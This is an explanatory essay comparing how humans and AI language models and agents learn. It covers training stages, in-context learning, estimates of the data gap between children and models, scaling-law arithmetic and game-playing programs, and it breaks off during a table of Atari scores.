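# How sample efficiency and on-the-job learning differ between humans and AI agents

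## How people and language models learn

Sample efficiency measures how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance, given what it already knows. On-the-job learning is lasting improvement at a particular job that comes from doing it. People do well at both. The AI systems that companies now use for office work and programming learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and most undergo no lasting change while they work.

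Most of these systems run on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model handles text as tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. To predict the next token, it puts the tokens so far through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and a large model has billions of them. Training sets the weights, so at any stage of developing or using a model, it helps to know what data the model receives and whether its weights change.

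### One model, from raw text to deployment

Companies publish little about the data behind their best models, but Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data, code and intermediate versions of a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI and its university partners. The larger size has 32 billion weights. Commercial systems have since become much more capable, but it went through the usual training stages, and outsiders can inspect each one.

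Pretraining, the first and largest stage, ran over 5.5 trillion tokens. About three quarters of the mix was web pages and about 14 percent was academic PDFs. The rest was program code, mathematics and a little Wikipedia. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes an error, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. The error is near zero when p is near one and grows large when p is small. For every weight, the program works out which direction would reduce the average error and moves the weight a small step that way. Each step for the 32-billion-weight model averaged the error over about 8 million tokens, so pretraining took well over half a million steps, and a single web page had very little effect on any of them.

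The team then continued the same kind of training on better-chosen text, a stage called midtraining. They did two parallel runs, each on 100 billion tokens heavy in mathematics, code and question answering, and averaged the resulting weights. The model's average score on a group of math tests rose from 48.4 to 69.7, although the two runs together added less than 4 percent to the token count. The team then trained the model on a further 100 billion tokens, with many long documents, which extended its context window (the amount of text it can take into account at once) from about 8,000 tokens to about 65,000. The math average fell to 61.4 over that stage, which shows that training that adds one ability can weaken another.

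The stages after this use much less data, in *Olmo 3* as in similar models. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the final stages of SmolLM3, a comparable open model, used about a third of one percent as many tokens as the stages before them. Olmo's fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data, used about 2.25 million prompts with worked answers, most of them written by other language models. Ettinger and colleagues then trained Olmo on 200,000 pairs of answers, one from a strong model and one from a weak one, to favor the stronger answer. On a smaller development version of the model, further imitation of the strong answers alone lowered the average test score from 70.3 to 64.5, while training on the contrast between strong and weak answers raised it to 72.9. So what a model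 learns from a text depends a good deal on the training method, which a count of tokens doesn't measure.

The last training stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which is training on many attempts at tasks whose results a program can check. Olmo received about 105,000 prompts. For a math problem the model writes several attempts, and a checking program gives each a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. The update depends on how each attempt compares with its group:

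advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Suppose two attempts out of eight succeed. The average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25, and training makes the tokens of the successful attempts more likely and those of the failed ones less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing, so the team discarded such groups. An attempt averaged more than 10,000 tokens, which is a lot of writing in exchange for one number. (Open-ended chat has no reference answer to check, and for those prompts another language model supplied the score.)

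The weights changed at every one of these stages, but they stop changing at deployment, when people begin to use the model. After a year of use, a copy of Olmo has the same weights it had on the day of release. Some products do keep training. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, mentions one in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests edits to programmers, continues to learn from which of its suggestions they accept. However, it learns the same thing from all its users, and products that learn separately for each workplace remain rare.

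### One person, from childhood to a first job

Ana is an imaginary programmer. In her first years she hears speech while she also sees faces, drops objects and gets responses from adults when she asks for something. Nobody cleans or sorts this material for her. By school age she talks fluently, having heard only a tiny fraction as many words as Olmo's pretraining text contains. The strengths of the connections between her brain cells are the nearest thing she has to weights, and they change throughout these years.

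School adds textbooks, worked examples and exercises that a teacher marks. This loosely resembles fine-tuning and RLVR. However, a teacher often points to the line where the algebra went wrong, while Olmo's checking program returns a single 1 or 0 for the whole solution. Ana also continues the earlier kind of learning while she studies, picking up words and manners from her friends.

Then she joins a company and starts working on its codebase. She reads code, breaks something, gets comments from a reviewer, and asks a colleague why the billing module has two versions. These lessons are by-products of the work. Each comes once, and many apply only at this company. Patel repeats a common remark among employers that a new hire often makes no net contribution for six months or more. He offers no data, but most people who have trained a colleague will recognize the pattern. By the end of the year,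 Ana is better at this job than she was at the start, and she keeps that improvement from one day to the next.

Ana's life has no stage that corresponds to deployment, since doing her job changes her brain. Patel's claim that people have no division at all between lasting parameters and temporary activity seems too strong, since anyone can hold a phone number in mind for a few seconds and then forget it. Still, nothing wipes Ana's memory at the end of a working session.

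### Learning inside a session

A deployed model can also adapt to information in its current input without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. For example, a model given three invoices with the correct category beside each can often categorize a fourth in the same way. As the model processes each token, it stores a set of intermediate numbers that it uses when processing later tokens. Patel calculates that in Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, this store grows by 320 kilobytes per token of input. The weights have space for only 0.075 bits per token of training text (70 billion weights of 16 bits each, divided by 15 trillion tokens), a 35-million-fold difference. Storage space is not the same as learning, but the difference suggests why a model can use a detail that appears only once in its input, and why the input can't grow indefinitely.

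An agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps. The model writes a command, such as one to open a file. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the output to the context window, and the model uses that output to write its next command. The software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions is called the harness. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that a harness is built on assumptions about what the model cannot do alone, and that these assumptions can become outdated as models improve. One of Anthropic's Claude models tended to finish tasks too early as its context window filled, so the company's engineers built a harness that cleared the window at intervals. An agent's test score therefore always reflects both the model and the harness.

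An AI agent can face a situation like Ana's. A developer opens Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on a project with its own conventions: two-space indentation, a test run before every commit, and a particular folder for the code that answers outside requests. The agent puts a new file in the wrong folder. The developer corrects it, the correction enters the context window, and the agent uses the right folder for the rest of the session. It needed only one correction, so it adapted about as quickly as Ana did. The next morning the developer starts a new session, which, according to Anthropic's documentation, "begins with a fresh context window." The model's weights haven't changed, so the correction is lost. The agent may work out the convention again from the existing files, or it may make the same mistake.

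The usual remedy is to write things down. The harness can load a file of project instructions and the agent's earlier notes at the start of every session, and Anthropic recommends adding to the instructions when the agent makes the same mistake twice. But the notes take up space in the window, and Anthropic advises keeping each instruction file under 200 lines because the agent follows longer ones less reliably. Keeping everything in one session doesn't solve the problem either, because even a window of a million tokens fills up, and the quality of the work declines well before it does, as the software engineer Osmani points out in *Long-running Agents*.

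### Three separate questions

The claim "AI learns more slowly than people" can mean three things, and it is true of the agent in this example under some of those meanings and false under others.

*Training efficiency* is about how much data it took to produce the system. Models look poor by this measure, and Patel puts them at a millionth of human efficiency, though he doesn't derive the figure. Any such ratio depends on what counts as a sample. After the first release of *Olmo 3*, Ettinger and colleagues continued reinforcement learning on the same prompts, from 750 steps to 2,300, and the score on an unfamiliar test of instruction following rose from 47.6 to 68.1. The gain required no new prompts, but it took about three times as many attempts in total. Patel gives a similar example, EfficientZero, a game-playing program that would probably beat a human novice after each had spent two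 hours on an unfamiliar Atari game. However, the program rehearses dozens of moves in simulation for every move in the real game, so whether it is more efficient than the novice depends on whether the rehearsals count.

*Adaptation within a task* is how fast the trained system picks up something new while it works. The agent did well here, since a single correction changed its behavior. Optimists about current methods think this is the quantity that matters, because a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Prior knowledge complicates the measurement for both people and agents, because an agent that has processed millions of code repositories needs only a hint to grasp a folder convention, and so does a programmer in her tenth year on the job.

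*Retention* is whether what was learned is still there later. The agent retained nothing unless someone had saved a note. A model can therefore adapt quickly and retain nothing, while pretraining is slow but leaves knowledge in the weights for as long as people use the model. Human retention is far from perfect, but people don't need to decide in advance which lessons to write down.

An agent can be better at one of these than the other, but the two are related. Patel describes the link that matters most for work. A single job produces little data, so to keep its lessons in the weights, the model has to learn from little data during training, which models do badly. In-context learning works with little data, but the agent doesn't retain what it learned. Its poor retention is therefore partly a result of inefficient training.

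### Why the comparison became a public dispute

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can, came to depend on continual learning, meaning lasting updates to a system during deployment. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, called continual learning "a huge bottleneck" on the way to AGI. Large companies had not rebuilt their work around language models, and Patel blamed the models' missing abilities rather than stodgy management. A detailed reply by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, was less skeptical about the pace of progress. Two well-known researchers gave interviews to the Dwarkesh Podcast that autumn. Andrej Karpathy put AGI a decade away, and Ilya Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people." In December Patel argued, in a post preserved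 in a forum copy as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, that either models will soon learn on the job, which makes companies' efforts to train them on web browsers and spreadsheets pointless, or they will not, and AGI is not imminent. This argument leaves out the possibility that the companies are betting on, which Patel describes in his later essay. If enough RLVR produces agents that adapt very well within a session, and if a context window can hold the equivalent of a new employee's first six months, then lasting changes to the weights may be unnecessary. Patel doubts that this will be enough, but he calls it an open empirical question whether RLVR generalizes that far.

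## How much data each needs

Sample efficiency becomes a number only when someone has fixed a task, a score to reach on it and a starting point. Dividing the samples one learner needs by the samples another needs then gives a ratio:

data ratio = samples the model needs ÷ samples the person needs

In the folder example, Ana and the coding agent each needed one correction, so the ratio is 1. If we count from birth for Ana and from untrained weights for the agent, the ratio is in the tens of thousands, because the agent's model processed trillions of tokens before it could use a correction at all. The ratio also changes with the unit, such as hours of practice or attempts at a problem, and with the task, such as holding a conversation or judging whether a sentence is grammatical. People who quote a single ratio have chosen a starting point, a unit and a task, often without stating them.

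### Words heard and tokens processed

Patel's figure of a millionth has simple arithmetic behind it, which he supplies in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). He assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that gives

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words.

Patel puts the training data of frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Dividing 10 trillion by 210 million gives about 50,000, and dividing 200 trillion gives almost a million, so "close to a million fold" is the top of his range. These ratios divide tokens by words. At three quarters of a word per token, 210 million words are 280 million tokens, which lowers every ratio by a quarter. An essay on the forum LessWrong disputes the size of the gap. The largest training sets among the open models it lists are 36 trillion tokens for Qwen 3 and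 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Divided by 280 million tokens, those give ratios of about 130,000 and 140,000, and Olmo's 5.5 trillion gives about 20,000.

The human word count is no more certain. Patel's assumption comes to nearly 12 million words a year, which is high for a child. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate of 2 to 7 million a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12, including speech the child only overhears. Reading adds a lot later on. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates that a 20-year-old who grew up among talkative people and reads two or three books a week may have taken in 400 million words, compared with about 30 million for someone who grew up with little talk and no books. For a corpus of 40 trillion tokens, these estimates give ratios of 75,000 and 1 million. Frank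 points out that even a child who hears very little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

All of these ratios compare how much language each learner received, but sample efficiency is defined by how much each needed to reach the same score. A frontier model also knows subjects that a 12-year-old doesn't, such as contract law and organic chemistry. Nobody knows how few tokens a model would need to match only what the 12-year-old knows.

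The BabyLM Challenge holds the amount of data fixed and compares scores. Entrants trained language models on at most 100 million words, roughly a childhood's worth, and more than half of the text was transcribed or scripted speech. The best entry scored higher on the challenge's tests of grammar and language understanding than Llama 2, a Meta model trained on trillions of words. On those tests, then, most of the million-fold gap in data disappears. But the rules limited the amount of text and not how many times a model could train on it, as *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* notes, and no child hears all the words of her childhood several times. The paper also reports that even the most impressive entries couldn't produce and understand basic questions, which children can do by age two.

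*Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of videos of individual children aged 6 to 36 months and found a similar split. The models' grammar improved acceptably with more data, but their performance on meaning and world knowledge improved more slowly than that of models trained on synthetic text. A ratio measured on grammar alone would therefore overstate the models' sample efficiency.

Even for one child and one task, the requirement doesn't stay still. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, and a few years later may repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, measured this change with parents' reports on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model,

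odds that a child says a given word = constant × age^κ

where κ (kappa) measures acceleration. If κ is 1, the odds grow in proportion to the total speech heard so far. Between 20 and 24 months a child's total grows by about 20 percent, and so would the odds. The fitted values of κ ran from 10.6 to 13.3, which means that the odds rise roughly sevenfold to elevenfold over those four months. Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children and found values around 1. Each additional word therefore gets cheaper for the child as she grows, and it doesn't for these models. Parents' reports do mix learning with talkativeness, so some of the acceleration may come from children who already knew a word and started to say it.

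### What the senses add

Children also take in visual data, which some researchers think reverses the comparison. In lecture slides from 2024, the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has received about 1.15 million gigabytes through the eyes, assuming 2 million optic nerve fibers that each carry 10 bytes a second over 16,000 waking hours. He put a model's training text at 20,000 gigabytes (10 trillion tokens of 2 bytes each), so the child had received about 57 times as much data. Under the same assumptions, a 12-year-old has received about 170 times as much.

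The weak number in LeCun's estimate is the 10 bytes a second for each optic nerve fiber. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, played films of natural scenes to guinea pig retinas and recorded the signals of the cells whose fibers form the optic nerve. Each type of cell sent 6 to 13 bits a second on average. (A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer, and a byte is eight bits.) A human retina has about a million such cells, which gives roughly 10 million bits a second, an eighth of LeCun's rate. The LessWrong essay uses this figure and multiplies it by 1.2 rather than 2 to cover both eyes, because they see mostly the same scene. It also updates the text to 40 trillion tokens and counts 4 bits for each, because much of any text is predictable from what came before. Over some 200 million waking seconds, the 12-year-old's retinas then send 2.4 × 10^15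 bits, which is 15 times the 1.6 × 10^14 bits in the corpus.

The figure of 15 is also uncertain. Koch and colleagues treated the cells as independent, although neighboring cells send partly the same information. Rates also vary with the species and the stimulus. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* cites rabbit cells that sent only 2 or 3 bits a second in response to flashes of light, which would lower the ratio to about 3 or 4. LeCun has lowered his estimate too. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he now puts a four-year-old's visual input and all the text on the internet at about 10^14 bytes each.

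A larger difficulty is deciding where in the visual system to count. *The restless brain* gives about 10 billion bits a second arriving at the retina, a million leaving it and only 10,000 reaching the layer of the visual cortex that receives the signal. Zheng and Meister, whose estimates appear in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, count 1.6 billion at the color-sensitive cells of one eye. Over the same 200 million seconds and against the same corpus, these rates give very different answers:

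| Where the count is taken | Bits per second | Compared with the text corpus, by age 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Light arriving at the retina | 10 billion | 12,500 times as much |
| Color-sensitive cells of one eye | 1.6 billion | 2,000 times as much |
| Optic nerves, from the guinea pig recordings | 12 million | 15 times as much |
| Optic nerves, in *The restless brain* | 1 million | about the same |
| Receiving layer of the visual cortex | 10,000 | one eightieth |

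People who have never had this stream are a better test of its importance than any of the rows. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain as a guide to future AI, wrote in a reply to the essay that, by his recollection, more than 99 percent of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual. Yet people born blind, and deafblind people, he argued, are about as capable as anyone else except where the missing sense is directly relevant. Patel makes the same argument and adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. It isn't obvious why signed conversation should count for so little. Neither of them cites a study.

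If they are right about the people, a learner can lose nearly all of the bits in LeCun's calculation and still reach the same general competence, so those bits can't be what makes up for the missing text. The argument is limited, because a blind child still hears, touches and moves, and a deafblind child still handles objects and gets responses from other people. Children may learn a great deal from each bit of this experience. Byrnes also observes that anyone who counts a child's vision should count the images in the models' training data, which LeCun left out of his slides.

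### The cost of one more skill

Even if pretraining is treated as the model's childhood and left out of the comparison, Patel argues that an educated adult can learn a new skill from little data and a pretrained model still can't. He says each skill requires at least hundreds of human experts to write sample answers, marking schemes and explanations of their reasoning, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. In RLVR the model then makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. Patel's evidence is the job listings of companies that recruit such experts, and an industry with billions of dollars in yearly revenue. This evidence shows what AI companies buy, which may be more than a model needs.

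*Technical Report: Full-Stack Fine-Tuning for the Q Programming Language* (2025), by a team from the bank Morgan Stanley and the company Prime Intellect, gives a full count of the data used to train models to write Q. Financial firms use Q to query large databases of trades, and little Q code is public. The team started with Qwen 2.5, a family of open models whose 32-billion-weight version solved 6.6 percent of the test problems with four tries at each. They continued pretraining on 1.48 million tokens of Q code and documentation, about the length of ten books, then fine-tuned the models on 542 problems, each expanded into eight exercises. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, sampling four attempts at a problem per round. The best model solved 59 percent of the test problems on its first try.

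This is far less than Patel describes. The team had a model translate existing Python solutions into Q instead of having a panel of experts write the problems. The team then ran the translations against test cases and manually checked those that passed. The 542 problems exclude failed translations, though, and most translations failed at first. The models also learned a narrower skill than a working knowledge of Q, because the exercises taught them to write Q in the style of Python, which practitioners don't do.

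The evidence on how much data humans need is little more than an anecdote. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tests models on deliberately strange programming languages, and each prompt includes the full documentation and worked examples. Its author wrote the reference solutions from that same material, with no other knowledge of the languages. A manual and a few examples were therefore enough for one trained programmer, given an unknown number of hours. Any test runs the author did also count as samples, which a count of manual pages would leave out.

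Strong models can also learn a lot from a manual. In the Q tests, Claude Opus 4 solved 39.7 percent of the problems in four tries. It solved 54.4 percent when the harness returned feedback after each failure, and 66.9 percent when it was also given notes on the language. The same help raised the untrained 32-billion-weight Qwen model's score only from 6.6 to 11.8 percent. So the amount of data needed to learn a skill depends heavily on the model, and a measurement on a weak model is a poor guide to how much a strong one needs.

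Two papers seem to disagree about whether documentation is enough for a model to learn a new programming language. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026), which covers languages with almost no public code, fine-tuned models beat the same models with examples or documentation in the prompt, and the prompts helped least on hard problems. In *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026), an agent learning the Cangjie language beat fine-tuning. The results probably differ because the agent could explore the documentation and run its code, while the models in the other study got fixed text. Programmers learn a new language in much the same way as the agent did, and trial runs should count as data for both. The Cangjie result covers a single language with good documentation, so it may not apply to others.

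Patel's hundred professors seem to be what it takes to make a skill dependable across a huge number of users. A strong model can start using a new language with much less data, probably close to the amount a programmer would use. For skills where no program can check the attempts, such as drafting a securities filing, no comparable count exists, and Patel's description may be more accurate.

### StarCraft and driving

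StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players build and command armies in real time. AlphaStar, a program from DeepMind, reached Grandmaster, the game's top rank. It first imitated 971,000 human games, which at ten minutes each come to about 18.5 years of play. Then it played against versions of itself. The LessWrong essay reconstructs the amount from the speed of the 12 parallel training setups:

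12 × 25,000 steps per second × 0.369 seconds of game per step × 44 days ≈ 13,300 years of play.

The essay compares this with a person who becomes competitive in well under a year of play, but gives no source for that claim. A competitive player is also well below Grandmaster, so the two learners are not at the same skill level. If a talented player needed a full year of play to reach the top, the ratio would be about 18 counting only the human games, and more than 13,000 including self-play.

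Which of the two counts to use depends on the purpose. A company short of data can leave out self-play, which needs no outside data. Byrnes thinks a comparison with people has to include it. He was writing about a similar program, AlphaZero, which played 40 million games against itself. People also rehearse in their heads, but they mostly stop attending to the world when they do, so in his view rehearsal replaces fresh experience rather than adding to the total. Either way, the human count omits the player's earlier years of using a mouse and playing other games.

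Driving is the most common example. A teenager learns to drive in 20 or 30 hours. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, and Tesla's customers have supervised its driving software for 10 billion miles. At 30 miles an hour, a teenager covers 600 miles in 20 hours. Waymo's total is about 330,000 times that distance, and Tesla's is about 17 million times.

Patel says people need 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than the companies' software, even counting the 16 years a teenager has spent learning how objects move. His claim holds for Tesla but not for Waymo. Sixteen years of waking life is about 93,000 hours. At 30 miles an hour, Tesla's total is 330 million hours, about 3,600 times as much, while Waymo's is under 7 million, or about 70 times. Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, and including them would raise its figure considerably. On the other hand,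 the totals may overstate the training data, because miles driven aren't necessarily used for training, and many were driven after the software had learned. The goals also differ, since a teenager has to pass a test, while a company has to satisfy regulators and the public about millions of trips. Tesla's software must also run on a computer in the car with 16 gigabytes of memory, which limits the size of the model.

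Byrnes accepts that comparing 30 hours with billions of miles is unfair. He proposes a fairer test, in which a general learning program gets the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, then 30 hours in a real car. He argues that no existing program could then drive like a person, or someone would have built self-driving cars that way. The essay's author agrees that some algorithmic ideas are missing but suspects that size is a large part of the problem, and gives a 60 percent chance that a vastly enlarged relative of EfficientZero could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. If that means two years of nonstop driving, it is still some 600 to 900 times a teenager's practice.

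## Why people need less data

The usual explanation for why people learn from so little data is that they already know a lot. A 16-year-old starting driving lessons knows how objects move, what pedestrians tend to do and what a red light means, so 20 hours of driving add one skill to many existing ones. Other explanations are evolution, the size of the brain and the mental rehearsal of events. Each explains part of the gap between people and AI agents, but researchers disagree about how much remains unexplained.

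### What players bring to a new game

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured the value of prior knowledge by making versions of a game in which players could use less of it. They built a short computer game in which a figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and goes to a door. They then altered the game while keeping the same layout and shortest route. For each version they recruited 120 new players online and told them nothing about the goal.

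| Change to the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes |
| Gravity pulls sideways | about 3 minutes |
| Arrow keys work in reverse | about 3 minutes |
| Ladders need an odd sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes |
| Plain colored blocks replace the pictures of objects | 4.3 minutes |
| Background textures hide which surfaces hold the player | 4.7 minutes |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as coins for spikes | 6.1 minutes |
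| Textures hide the surfaces, and no two surfaces look alike | 7.6 minutes |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 minutes |
| All visual cues about objects are hidden | 20 minutes |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before trying the door. When plain blocks replaced the pictures, only 42 of the 120 players did. The 20-minute figure is probably too low, because so many players gave up on the hardest version that the team raised the pay from $1 to $2.25.

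To check whether the altered screens were simply harder to make out, the team ran a reinforcement learning program on similarly altered versions of a smaller game, since the main one was too hard for it. Hiding the meaning of objects, their location or the usable surfaces made no significant difference to the program, which had no prior knowledge of these things. It slowed down only when things that worked alike looked different, needing nearly twice as many moves. Its network processes every part of an image in the same way, which builds in the assumption that similar-looking things behave similarly.

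On a simple early game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the program needed about 4 million, roughly 1,300 times as many. Hiding all the visual cues in the main game slowed people down only elevenfold, to about 20 minutes. At the same rate of pressing keys, that is about 60,000 presses, so they still finished a harder game with a small fraction of the program's practice. Some of that advantage comes from knowledge that still applied, such as that things fall and that games have goals. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they had great trouble finishing the game themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. No experiment can remove all of an adult's prior knowledge, so how much it contributes remains uncertain. The program was also an early one, and newer ones need much less practice.

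A commenter on the LessWrong essay pointed to the opposite experiment, in which researchers hand-coded human assumptions about objects, physics, agents and goals into a program. The program then learned Atari-style games almost as quickly as people do. A fairly ordinary learning method may therefore be enough to learn this quickly, at least in small games, if it starts with the right assumptions, though children have to get theirs without a programmer.

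Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. Dubey and colleagues made a small game with a robot, a princess and some hidden rewards. Thirty people assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as the people did.

Language is a harder case for this explanation. Frank found that children needed less input to learn each new word as they grew, while his small language models showed no such improvement, even though both were accumulating knowledge. Children must have some mechanism that uses earlier learning to speed up later learning. Large models can often learn an unfamiliar notation from a single example in their input, as the LessWrong essay points out. They may therefore have acquired a similar mechanism, but they needed trillions of tokens to do so.

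### What evolution could pass on

Babies as young as two months expect an object to move as one connected whole. They start grouping things by similarity at three to five months, but don't recognize individual objects quickly and accurately until 18 to 24 months. Dubey and colleagues observe that this order matches how important each kind of knowledge is in their game. The most useful assumptions appear so early that children may inherit them, or at least inherit a mechanism for learning them very quickly.

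Comparing a child with an untrained network is unfair if evolution pretrained the child's brain, but Patel argues that the genome is too small to store the results of such training. The genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so it holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. (Patel says 3 gigabytes, which would mean a full byte for each letter.) The brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, so there is at most about one bit of genome for every 17,000 synapses. Only 1 to 2 percent of the genome codes for proteins, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. The genome therefore can't store a list of trained connection strengths the way a file stores a model's weights.

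But a genome can specify a large structure without listing every part, as it does with the liver. The argument rules out inherited weights, but not inherited wiring patterns, learning rules or rewards. Patel agrees with much of this. He thinks evolution found the equivalent of good training settings and a good measure of error, while the learning itself happens within a lifetime.

Adam Marblestone, a guest on Patel's podcast, argued that the measure of error was the more important find. On this view, people learn quickly partly because hunger, pain, social approval and curiosity direct them to useful lessons. According to the LessWrong essay, the best evidence is Agent57, a program with a built-in reward for novelty that passed the standard human score on all 57 games of an Atari test. One was Montezuma's Revenge, where points are so rare that most programs never score. But this result is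 about which games a program can learn at all, not how little play it needs. Byrnes, who has written a lot about reward design, doubts that rewards explain much of the gap, according to the essay.

The learning rule people inherit might also be better than the one engineers use. The essay argues that this is unlikely, because brain cells have to work with local, noisy signals, and the learning rules neuroscientists have proposed for them perform worse on computer hardware than the standard method. This argument is reasonable but inconclusive, since nobody knows which rule the brain uses.

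### A larger network

Larger models need less data to reach the same error, and the brain may be larger than any model. The LessWrong essay sets 150 trillion synapses against a rumored 10 trillion weights for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a ratio of 15. A standard equation gives an estimate of how much data the extra size could save:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the model's average prediction error, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and data. The second term is the error due to the limited number of weights, and the third is the error due to limited data. Researchers find A, B, a and b by training many models and fitting the curve to the results.

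The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. Suppose a company has a fixed amount of computation and wants the lowest error. It can use 1 percent more weights and 1 percent fewer tokens at the same cost. That lowers the size term by a percent of its value and raises the data term by b percent. At the best split, the two changes cancel:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The size term is therefore b/a times the data term, and the total error above E is

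(1 + b/a) × B/D^b.

With unlimited weights, the size term disappears. The data term can then grow to equal the old total without making the model any worse. If D′ is the number of tokens that the unlimited model needs, then

B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b).

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the equation to more than 400 models in the 2022 paper that introduced the Chinchilla model. Their exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, give a factor of 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points from the colors in a published graph and repeated the fit. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and their corrected exponents lower the factor to 7.1. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested three ways of counting a model's weights and found that the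 key Chinchilla results held under each.

The equation is least reliable in exactly the situation that matters here, a huge model with little data. Besiroglu and colleagues left out the five runs with the fewest tokens per weight, because their errors were far higher than the curve allowed. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found the same weakness in two other sets of runs and proposed raising the sum of the two terms to a power k. The formula for the factor stays the same, since k applies to both sides and cancels, but the fitted exponents change:

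| Fit | a | b | Data saved by unlimited size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Chinchilla fit | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| Videau and colleagues, another group's runs, standard equation | 0.27 | 0.24 | 14 times |
| The same runs, with the power k | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Videau and colleagues, their own runs, standard equation | 0.34 | 0.31 | 8.1 times |
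| The same runs, with the power k | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

The version with k predicted held-out runs more accurately on both of these sets, and the two versions did about equally well on the original Chinchilla measurements, so the lower factors deserve more trust. All of the factors are far below a thousand. The brain is also finite, and with the exponents of Besiroglu and colleagues, a model 15 times larger needs only about 3.9 times less data. A synapse may be equivalent to more than one weight, but this hardly matters because even an infinite number of weights would save so little data.

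The derivation also assumes that the model began with the best split between weights and tokens. Many models have fewer weights and more training tokens than that, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Olmo has 32 billion weights and was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, or about 170 tokens per weight, while the corrected Chinchilla fit puts the best ratio at around 20. With the constants from that fit, Olmo's size term is 0.107 and its data term is 0.046, so unlimited weights would cut the data it needs by a factor of about 27. It would still need 200 billion tokens, about 700 times what a person takes in by 18 on Patel's count.

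If a model is so small that the size term alone is larger than the error a task allows, no amount of data will be enough, so the possible saving in data has no limit. The LessWrong essay makes a similar argument about self-driving cars. The computer in a Tesla has room for about 32 billion weights at most, so the software may need enormous amounts of data to make up for its small size. Patel's factor of 10 doesn't refute this, although neither he nor the essay shows that driving follows this kind of equation.

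### Practice inside a learned model

In RLVR, a language model learns from attempts it actually made. A program can also learn a world model, which predicts what would happen after an action, and then practice against those predictions.

EfficientZero V2, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) built for games and robot control, is one of the most sample-efficient programs of this type. Their Atari test allows 100,000 decisions, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. The program's four parts are trained together. The first compresses the screen into a short list of numbers, called a state. The second takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and the reward. The third estimates which actions are promising, and the fourth estimates how much reward will eventually follow.

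Before each move, the program picks up to eight candidate actions and runs 16 simulations of where they lead, dropping the weaker candidates as it goes. It then plays the best one in the real game and stores the result. A training process repeatedly draws 256 stored moments and redoes the search from each with a recent version of the program. The four parts learn to match the states and rewards that actually followed, as well as the better choices and estimates that the search produced. An hour later, the program can therefore still learn something new from a moment in the first ten minutes of play.

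Wang and colleagues report a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. On the same scale multiplied by 100, their individual scores work out as follows:

| Range | Games |
|---|---|
| Over 1,000 | Breakout 1,383, Demon Attack 1,244 |
| 400 to 1,000 | Asterix 743, Krull 701, Boxing 624, Crazy Climber 406 |
| 100 to 400 | Road Runner 351, Assault 295, Bank Heist 176, Gopher 168, James Bond 160, Up N Down 132, Kung Fu Master 127, Qbert 120, Pong 118 |
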